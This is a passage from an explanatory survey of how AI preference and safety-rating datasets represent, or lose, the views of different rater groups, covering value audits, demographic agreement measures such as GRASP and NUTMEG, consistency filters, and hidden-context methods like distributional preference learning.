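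To check the tags, three native speakers tagged each prompt in a sample covering six languages. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the cultural tags, agreement among the speakers ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 across languages, and the model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Agreement on places was above 0.7 in every language except Korean. Sahu and colleagues attribute the low cultural scores to the ambiguity of culture and consider the tags reliable enough for large-scale trends. The tags are plausibly reliable enough to show a gap as wide as 65% to 1%, but not small differences. Errors may also be more common for some cultures than for others. The model did worst on prompts in traditional Chinese characters, and if it fails to recognise a culture's references, that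 culture will look more absent than it is.

A place tag records what an item is about, not who wrote or judged it. The question about the Egyptian wedding probably came from a visitor. India is the most common place in the cultural items of both the pretraining and the instruction set, but this doesn't show that any Indians judged the answers. In UltraFeedback, an AI model made all the choices, so even its cultural items contain no human preferences between answers. Tagging can therefore show that a subject is missing, but it can't show whether the people concerned helped write or judge the items that cover it.

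### Recovering values from the choices

Counting topics also doesn't show which side the raters took. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to audit preference data for values. The team used journals of philosophy and related fields to list seven kinds of value, including knowledge, civility, and justice and rights. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and used the labels to train a classifier. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its results and found 84% correct. Knowledge was the most common value in all three datasets, at 34% to 78% of items, and justice and rights was the rarest, at less than 2% in each.

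However, these labels mostly describe the subject of the conversation. HH-RLHF stores the answers raters chose and the ones they rejected, and the two sets have almost the same profile. The classifier assigned justice and rights to 1.76% of each, and knowledge to 33.8% of the chosen answers and 33.7% of the rejected ones. It read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the final reply, so in long conversations it may have read the same text twice.

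The hand labels have a similar limit, because they record which value a conversation involves but not whether the chosen answer supports it. The researchers filed one conversation under civility and tolerance even though the chosen answer demeaned women. They filed another under justice and rights, in which a user asks why it is wrong to hit a dog they own and the assistant replies that hurting dogs is illegal. An audit of this kind can show that animal welfare rarely came up, but not whether raters favored the dog's interests or the owner's.

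Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look instead at how the two answers in a pair differ. Their method has three steps:

1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
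2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any description that does not reliably match the feature.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices, allowing for the fact that raters often prefer longer answers.

The regression has this form, where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

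P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

A positive β means raters tended to favour the feature, and a negative β means they tended to avoid it. Nobody has to name the values in advance, so the method can find preferences that an auditor would not have thought to look for. The features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset also included raters' written reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for a random set of inactive features.

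The researchers applied this to seven datasets and found opposite preferences on refusals. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often than answers that did not. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusals won 31 points less often, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Developers commonly mix preference datasets. If they combine these two, the model's behaviour may depend on how many examples come from each.

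Movva and colleagues treated the LMArena votes as errors and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs. A small reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance elsewhere did not decline. There is a strong case for reversing labels when the winning answer helps with a crime, but a developer could use the same method to remove any view it dislikes, including a minority's view of what counts as harm. Publishing the features and the number of reversed labels would let outsiders see what the developer had overruled.

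The features do not explain why the datasets differ. LMArena and HH-RLHF have different raters, prompts and candidate answers, and any of these could matter. A preference about a feature can also look like a value judgement without being one. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' preference dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters who gave a political position were centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant.

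In the same dataset, answers in paragraphs won 48 points less often than answers in bullet points, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. The researchers could estimate that share only because the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

### When all the answers are alike

Raters cannot express a view that none of the available answers reflects, and sometimes the answers barely differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

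Suppose a strict rater thinks an assistant should push people back to work, and a relaxed rater thinks it should leave them alone. Let v be how hard an answer pushes, from 0 to 1, and let w be how much a rater likes being pushed, with a negative value for dislike. If two answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × (v(A) − v(B))))

The strict rater might have a w of 2 and the relaxed rater a w of −2. If neither answer pushes at all, the exponent is zero and both raters choose A half the time, so their choices don't show that their views are opposite.

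If A pushes very slightly, with a v of 0.05, the strict rater chooses A 52.5% of the time and the relaxed rater 47.5%. Telling 52.5% from a coin flip with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 comparisons from people with the strict rater's view. If A instead tells the user to get started on the task, with a v of 1, the strict rater chooses A 88% of the time and the relaxed rater 12%. Fewer than ten comparisons would usually be enough to tell these views apart.

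*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how people often rate greetings and routine factual answers only because the task requires it, so these ratings carry no information about values. The paper recommends filtering out this material or using it only for basic quality checks. That would remove noise but would not recover the preferences that raters had no chance to express.

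### How far models' answers fall short of people's preferences

In their five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues scored people's choices and models' answers on two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

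Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60. Each prompt came with an answer from either end of a scale, a balanced answer, and the default answer of a Llama model from Meta. The researchers scored participants by the answers they chose, then had GPT-4o place the open-ended answers of 21 models on the same scales. GPT-4o's placements matched the researchers' labels in 80–91% of cases.

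People's scores were spread across all four combinations of values, but almost all the models' scores in English fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

That figure leaves out the default answer, which people picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. The researchers reasonably excluded it because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so one end of the scale often had two answers and the other only one. But excluding such a common choice also makes people look further from the models than their choices were. With the default included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though a substantial share in every country remained on the survival side. The finding that people vary more than models is therefore better supported than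 the figure of 41%.

Recruiting raters from more countries would not help much, because the two scales explained little of the difference between countries on these everyday prompts. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, would not work well either, because Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

### Making the answers differ

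Developers usually sample each candidate answer independently, so the candidates can all be slight variations of the model's most typical answer. Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. Zhang and colleagues achieved this with a single instruction that asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values.

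For the message about procrastination, GPT-4o now suggested that the user might need a break or some human connection, offered to talk through the task, proposed five minutes of work, and said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the models tested, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

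The researchers then tested whether the new sets made values easier to learn. Using prompts from PRISM, they compared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one model. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows results for the smaller of the two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Each figure is the trained model's win rate against the same model before this training, with GPT-4o judging which answer better expressed the value, so 50% means no change.

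| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model with the new instruction did better than 21 models without it, though the gains varied across training methods. The exception was for survival values, when the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples in its prompt instead of training it. Negatively correlated answers then produced a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for the answers from 21 models.

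The experiment shows that varied answers can transmit a value to a model. But because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, the experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way would satisfy the people who hold that value. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for values outside the two scales.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method with human raters and released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but every rater needed some English to follow the instructions and explain their choices, so people who speak no English are missing.

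Some subjects are missing from part of the data too. Raters responded both to their own prompts and to a prepared list, and the researchers' instructions for generating that list excluded politics, health, hate speech, and human and civil rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then fewer people judged the same question. Public consultations on AI can have a similar gap when organisers select the prompts in advance.

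### Checking the options before anyone rates them

The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method use only the answers, so a developer can look for missing options before paying raters for any judgments. These steps identify what the researchers call measurable preferences, which are the differences between the answers that raters could express a view on.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to talk to the model about something that mattered to them or reflected their values. Yet Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed from one another mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the subject, while Community Alignment's differed more in substance, such as whether they offered practical steps or advice on mindset. A developer who runs this check and finds no feature related to religion can generate new answers before recruiting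 raters.

However, with only 32 features per dataset, the check will probably miss a view that matters on just a few prompts. Asking a model for diverse values can also miss views, because the model can produce only the alternatives it associates with the prompt. If the prompt is about disciplining a pet, the model might produce a refusal, a list of punishments and an appeal to compassion, but omit the distinction dog handlers make between a sharp tug on the lead and a blow.

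Raters can fill this gap if they are allowed to write their own answers. In a pilot for their survey, Zhang and colleagues invited about 200 people in each country to describe the answer they wanted when none of the options suited them. Participants also wrote their own answers to four other prompts, and the researchers sorted these by the values they reflected. A dog handler in such a study could supply the missing answer, and the developer could then offer it to the other raters.

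## Disagreement between recorded groups

An auditor who has each rater's votes and some facts about the rater can directly test the effect of a group's absence by removing the group's ratings and seeing which labels change. The test needs far more raters per item than the usual three to five, because otherwise most items have too few judgments from the group to compare. Few datasets allow this test. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from.

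### Datasets built to compare groups

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. Because everyone judged the same conversations, one group can't appear stricter because it saw worse material. A companion set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from 173 raters in India and the United States. It allows comparisons between the two countries, but each rater saw only some of the conversations.

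*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a similar dataset for text-to-image models. It has 1,000 prompt-image pairs, sorted into bias (450), sexually explicit content (300) and violence (250). The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person scored about 50 pairs from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Each pair received 32 ratings on average.

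Balancing combinations of traits prevents the gap that single-trait quotas allow, but the categories are still broad. DIVE's "East Asian" group includes people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern. None of the 30 groups includes anyone who lived outside the United Kingdom and the United States, didn't speak fluent English, or had less than a technical or community college education.

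### Who saw harm that others missed

In DIVE, women gave the images an average score of 1.08 for harm to themselves, compared with 0.85 for men. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while the three age groups were almost identical. Scores overlapped a great deal between groups. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters judged harm to others, this probability fell to 0.53.

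*Just a strange pic* (2025) compared women's and men's safety ratings for sets of images with and without depictions of women. Women's ratings differed from men's on every set, so the depictions did not cause the gender gap.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety review to find which labels would change if a group were absent, since average scores don't show this. They drew five ratings of each pair from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted which pairs were unsafe only by the group's average. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pairs that came up in at least half of the runs. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters passed. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit pairs that others passed, and Black raters flagged several violent ones. Women flagged 9 to 14 pairs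 in each category that men passed, while men flagged few that women passed.

Some of those 24 to 28 pairs are probably flukes. Only about six people from each ethnic group rated a given pair, so every draw of five used nearly the same people. Repeating the draw cannot show whether six other members of the group would have agreed. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because it uses about 16 ratings from each group.

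Outsiders can also see more harm in content about a group than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Leaving out a group's ratings can therefore make a model either too strict or too lax about content concerning that group.

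### How the groups compared with experts

Every DICES-350 conversation also has a label from a safety expert, which a panel of five other experts checked. The expert's label differed from the raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert considered the conversation unsafe but most raters did not, and in 4%, most raters considered it unsafe but the expert did not.

DIVE shows the opposite pattern. In an earlier report on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found that 25% of images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse raters. The gap was widest for bias. For violence, experts sometimes flagged images that the diverse raters accepted. Black raters used the two highest scores most often. White raters used them least often, but when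 they did, they agreed with the experts more than any other ethnic group. Latino raters agreed with the experts least.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often experts and the public disagree in general. DIVE's images came from a public contest to find harmful ones, and the researchers favoured those that divided opinion. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the person who submitted the image called it unsafe but none of the five experts did. The researchers also took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which makes the diverse pool look stricter. Nobody recorded the experts' demographics, so the data can't show whether they judged differently because of their training or their backgrounds.

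### Measuring whether a group shares a view

A difference in averages may come from a few extreme raters. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a test of whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and outsiders

An index of 1 means membership makes no difference. A higher index suggests a shared view that outsiders don't hold. An index below 1 means members agree with outsiders more than with one another, which suggests the category combines people with different views.

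The framework works with several measures of agreement. For their main results, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha within the group and a close relative of it, cross-replication reliability, between members and outsiders. Both have the form

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three dog handlers and three other people judge four answers about training a dog.

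| The answer recommends | Handler 1 | Handler 2 | Handler 3 | Other 1 | Other 2 | Other 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the dog | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| A sharp tug on the lead | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| A shock collar | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Treats | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The three handlers' judgments form three pairs on each answer, or 12 in all. Two pairs disagree, both about the shock collar, so the observed disagreement is 2/12, or 16.7%. The handlers gave five "unsafe" and seven "safe" judgments. Two judgments picked at random from those 12 would differ 53.0% of the time. Agreement within the group is therefore 1 − 16.7/53.0, or 0.69.

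Pairing each handler with each of the others gives 36 pairs. Ten of these pairs disagree (27.8%), compared with 51.4% expected by chance, so agreement with outsiders is 0.46. The index is 0.69/0.46, or 1.49.

An index this high could be luck. GRASP checks this with a permutation test, which shuffles the raters' demographic labels many times and counts how often a random group produces a result as extreme as the real one. Here there are only 20 ways to choose three "handlers" from six people, and seven of them, including the real one, give an index of at least 1.49. Chance would produce such a result 35% of the time, so it is no evidence of a shared view.

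If researchers test many groups at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 will appear distinctive even if none is. The researchers therefore also report which results remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the groups identified as different.

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Among the ethnic groups, only Latino raters stood out, with an index of 1.14. Combining gender and ethnicity revealed more differences between groups.

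| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White raters as a whole had an unremarkable index of 0.91 because men and women moved it in opposite directions. White men had the most distinctive view, choosing "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Their index was the only one in the table that remained significant after the correction, but it is based on only nine people. Asian women agreed so little with one another that it would be a mistake to treat them as a group with one view.

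Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied the index to D3, in which more than 4,000 people from eight world regions judged whether online comments were offensive. With more raters, more results survived the correction, including those for North America (1.31), Western Europe (1.22) and sub-Saharan Africa (1.36). The highest index was 2.23, for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries. It was that high mainly because their agreement with outsiders was only 0.061. Dividing by such a small number makes the index unstable. If agreement with outsiders had been 0.101, the index would have been 1.36.

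In DIVE, Black raters had an index of 1.12. The index was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, and 1.06 for those who were older. All of these figures except the 1.06 remained significant after the correction. Young raters as a whole had an index of 1.04, so an audit by age alone would have missed the distinct view of young Black raters.

The most distinctive group in the chatbot data therefore leaned towards "safe", while the most distinctive group in the image data came from a part of the pool that reported more harm. The index doesn't show which way a group leans, so an auditor also needs the ratings. A developer also can't assume that the traits that mattered for one task will matter for the next. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot in which a varied pool rates every item, then balancing the larger pool on the traits that mattered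 in the pilot.

### Telling a minority view from carelessness

The index cannot show whether a disagreement is worth keeping. Members of a group might disagree with outsiders because they received worse instructions, and a few members who click at random can hide a view the group really shares. *NUTMEG* addresses the second problem by estimating each group's view and each rater's reliability together.

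NUTMEG assumes that every group has one true label for each item. Raters who are paying attention give their group's label, and those who aren't "spam", following a personal habit such as always choosing the same answer. The older filter MACE works the same way but assumes one true label for everyone. If several handlers disagree with the other raters in the same way, MACE therefore treats them as unreliable, while NUTMEG can treat their votes as evidence that handlers hold a different view.

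Suppose a handler pays attention 90% of the time and gives the group's label when they do, but otherwise flips a coin between "safe" and "unsafe". Overall, the handler gives the group's label 95% of the time. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, one "safe" vote makes it 95% likely that the group's label is "safe". The same vote from a handler who pays attention half the time makes it only 75% likely. Two "safe" votes from handlers who pay attention 90% of the time raise the probability to 99.7%. NUTMEG estimates how attentive each rater is from how well their votes fit those of their group across many items.

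The researchers tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Raising the average rate of spam from zero to 25% reduced accuracy on the minority's labels by about four percentage points. But when the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, which could lead an auditor to report a minority view that does not exist.

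A further test varied the minority's size, with 10% spam and real disagreement on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item recovered 92% of its labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item recovered a smaller share. This is because an item gets an average of only 1.5 minority votes in both cases (30% of five or 10% of 15), and some items get none.

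The 92% is also only about 12 points better than copying the majority's labels, which would be right about 80% of the time because the two groups agreed on 80% of items. An auditor cares about the items where the groups disagreed, and if all the errors fell there, NUTMEG would get about two in five of them wrong.

The researchers tested NUTMEG on real data by using it to clean the training labels for models that predict each group's judgments. Predictions improved for politeness, but not significantly for offensiveness. The researchers excluded groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for very small groups.

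NUTMEG assumes one true label per group, which causes problems when a group is divided. If Asian women in DICES-350 disagree because the category covers people with different outlooks, NUTMEG will treat some of their disagreement as carelessness. It preserves the views of groups that somebody chose to enter into the model, but loses some of the differences within them.

### When a filter removes a view

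Other filters ignore groups and look only at whether each person is consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied one to data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and then calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

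A value near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as their scores in general. On average, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Across all raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65. Treating the inconsistent raters as noise therefore raises the average harm score as well as making the labels more consistent.

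Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but their more detailed results suggest a smaller effect. When they simulated panels of five raters, 17 of the 150 labels changed if they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed if they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to combine the two comparisons, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent half alone changed about 11% of the labels, which is still a lot for a step that developers often treat as routine cleaning.

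The measure also penalises people who make fine distinctions. Suppose a dog handler scores five prompts about disciplining a dog at 10, 20, 85, 90 and 95, because two describe a tug on the lead and three describe beatings. Someone who objects to all physical discipline gives 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 1,370 and 26. If five randomly chosen scores from either person would have an average variance of 900, their inconsistency ratios are 1.52 and 0.03. The filter would keep the person who scores a tug almost the same as a beating and remove the handler, even though the handler's scores follow a clear rule.

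Such a filter can therefore remove a view, and with it any group that tends to hold it. Ghafouri and colleagues found no sign that the filter singled out a familiar demographic group. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. But that analysis included only 97 raters, too few to learn much about small groups, and it could not test unrecorded traits, such as experience with animals.

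There are still good reasons to filter out inconsistent raters. One rater in PRISM scored the same polite greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, raters gave scores more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases where two prompts were paraphrases of the same request. Repeating a question is a fairer check than comparing scores within a theme, because a rater with firm views would give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. A developer could then compare the share of raters in each group who fail this check.

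Raters removed by ordinary quality checks should also be compared by group. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their main DICES-350 analysis for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 men (23% of the men) and five women (8% of the women), none of them Latino. The men may have been more careless, but a man who sincerely considered every conversation safe would also have looked unreliable.

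DIVE's checks flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 tasks. This rule was likely to flag more men and more White raters, because both groups gave lower scores on average. Reviewers read each flagged person's answers and comments before deciding whether to discard them. That safeguard depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise sincere views they don't share.

### How much demographics explain

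Critics of demographic comparisons object that a person's age, gender or ethnicity reveals little about how that person will rate a given item. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what individuals think from their group's average. It describes a model that predicted individual raters' judgments of toxic comments. Adding components for each demographic group did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

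Recent measurements support the objection. Saakyan and colleagues analysed the eight datasets from their search with a model that splits each rating into an overall average, the item's severity, the rater's general leaning and noise. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation in raters' strictness by an average of 5.25%. Adding cultural zone, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and by their history, reduced it by 5.08%, so about 95% remained unexplained in each case.

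Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, also allowed each rater a personal baseline and found no demographic trait with a clear effect of its own in two datasets of hateful or offensive language. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the result is better evidence against large effects than against modest ones.

A trait that predicts individual ratings poorly can still change a majority label. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the difference between their averages accounts for 5% of the variation in how strict people are. The averages are then about 0.45 standard deviations apart, and knowing someone's group hardly helps in guessing their rating. But if the line between safe and unsafe for a borderline item falls midway between the two averages, about 59% of the stricter group will call it unsafe, compared with 41% of the other. (Noise in the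 ratings would bring both figures closer to 50%.) A pool that lacked one of the groups could therefore get the opposite label on that item, although the group's absence wouldn't change the label on clear cases.

Saakyan and colleagues estimate that ratings collected without regard to culture would label roughly 10% of items safe even though people from at least one cultural zone consider them unsafe. This estimate counts only missed harms, so it leaves out groups that would have wanted fewer refusals. In six of the datasets, adding cultural zone to demographics improved predictions.

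Traits can also matter for some texts and not others, which an overall average hides. Maurer and colleagues found in one of their datasets that hateful words affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. *PluriHarms* reports that demographic and psychological traits influenced harm ratings in combination rather than separately. Which traits matter also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics predicted little in DICES, but that age mattered for toxicity and race for politeness.

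The objection is therefore strong against using demographics to guess what an individual thinks, or to claim that ten raters from a group speak for all its members, but weaker against using them to decide whom to recruit. When recruiting, an auditor should compare groups separately on each kind of content, and should not leave a group out just because the overall effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues review earlier work in which raters' moral values and past behaviour often predicted safety ratings better than demographics did, but this information costs more to collect.

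## Finding groups that nobody recorded

To compare recorded groups, an auditor needs a column in the data for every trait that matters, and many datasets have no such columns. Even a long demographic questionnaire would miss the dog handlers unless it asked about work with animals. An auditor may still be able to find them through their judgments. If the same few raters keep disagreeing with the rest on the same kind of question, the auditor can find that pattern without knowing what those raters have in common.

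### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but never reaches the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The rater's identity is the most obvious example, because developers usually pool everyone's votes. The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. Some of the raters for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on all the choices has no information about which instruction each rater was following.

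Working conditions may also affect how raters vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. Nobody yet knows how strongly this affects preference data, but if the effect is large, a group that an auditor finds in the votes could be tired staff from the same office rather than people who share a perspective.

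### How a strong minority preference disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

Borda count of an answer = its average chance of winning against the other answers

The rule doesn't weigh choices by how much they matter to the people making them. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average customer would gain 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score and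 the assistant learns to leave it out.

If the low-income students gained a tenth of a point instead of 20, the votes would be the same. Likewise, an answer that badly hurts a fifth of raters gets the same votes as one that mildly annoys them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

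Whether this is a defect depends on how much the strength of people's preferences should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and ordinary elections don't count intensity either. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but they can differ when some answers divide people much more than others, which is likely on questions of value.

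The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that direct preference optimization has the same property. They give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants length | 0 | 1 | 4 |
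| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but under the Bradley-Terry formula they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. The trained model therefore favours medium summaries, even though nobody wants them much.

Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how strongly different groups favoured each option. They then calculated what would happen if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions, and the top option could change on 136. A group's preferred option can therefore lose because of which answers a developer happened to sample, even if every member of the group voted.

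### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy, trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. In the simpler of its two versions, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. The model can estimate the spread because contested answers have unusual records. Suppose A's average is 1 point above B's, and B's spread is 0.5. If A's spread is also 0.5, A wins 92% of the time, but if A's spread is 3, it wins only 63%. Against an answer 1 point better than itself, the contested answer wins 37% of the time instead of 8%. An answer that keeps losing to worse ones and beating better ones therefore gets a wide spread.

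The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where they knew what the hidden context was. They measured the share of variation in predicted scores that came from differences between answers, and attributed the rest to hidden context. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures differ so much that the measure is better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much is hidden in any one of them. A mixture of two large sets of choices is also far easier to detect than a group of 2%.

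The researchers suggest that developers start by using the spread to pick out answers for people to read. Developers can also rank each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, so that an answer some people would hate scores badly. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour. One reward model had preferred the harmful response for 32% of these prompts, and ranking by the bottom of the range reduced this to 13% without making the model less accurate about helpfulness. But a bell curve is symmetrical, so an answer that a few people badly need, such as the Pell Grant information, can receive the same penalty as one that a few people strongly object to.

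A spread for each answer also doesn't show which raters are on which side. If two answers each divide the raters in half, the spreads are identical whether the same half dislikes both answers or each half dislikes one. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe this as a loss of "persistent annotator identity" in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*.

One method looks for several complete scoring rules, each of which could belong to one group. It starts with a pool of random rules and puts the recorded choices in random order. It keeps the rules that agree with the first choice, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate every remaining rule. Repeating this with many new orders produces a varied set of rules, which the method alters slightly and filters again. A minority's choices come first in some of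 the orders, so a rule that fits the minority can survive. But a careless click can also come first, and the proof that supports the method assumes there are no careless clicks.

### Sorting raters into types

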